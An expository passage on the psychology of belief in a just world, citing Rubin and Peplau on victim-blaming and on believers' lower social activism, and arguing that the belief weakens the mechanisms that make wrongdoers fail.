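The corresponding inference, that people who fail are at fault, does more harm. Rubin and Peplau cite Germans under the Nazis who concluded that the people sent to the death camps must have deserved it. Someone who thinks poor people are to blame for their poverty has less reason to help them, and a patient who thinks illness is a punishment may blame himself for his cancer.

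Just-world belief may also weaken the mechanisms that make some wrongdoers fail. Most of these depend on people making the effort to report a fraud, refuse to trade or join a strike. Among 180 students in one of Rubin and Peplau's studies, stronger believers in a just world had taken part in less political and social activism (r = −0.29). This may be partly because they were more conservative and wanted less change. However, other studies found that believers gave harsher verdicts in mock trials. Still, if tenants expect a dishonest landlord to fail anyway, they have less reason to take him to court, which makes him less likely to fail.
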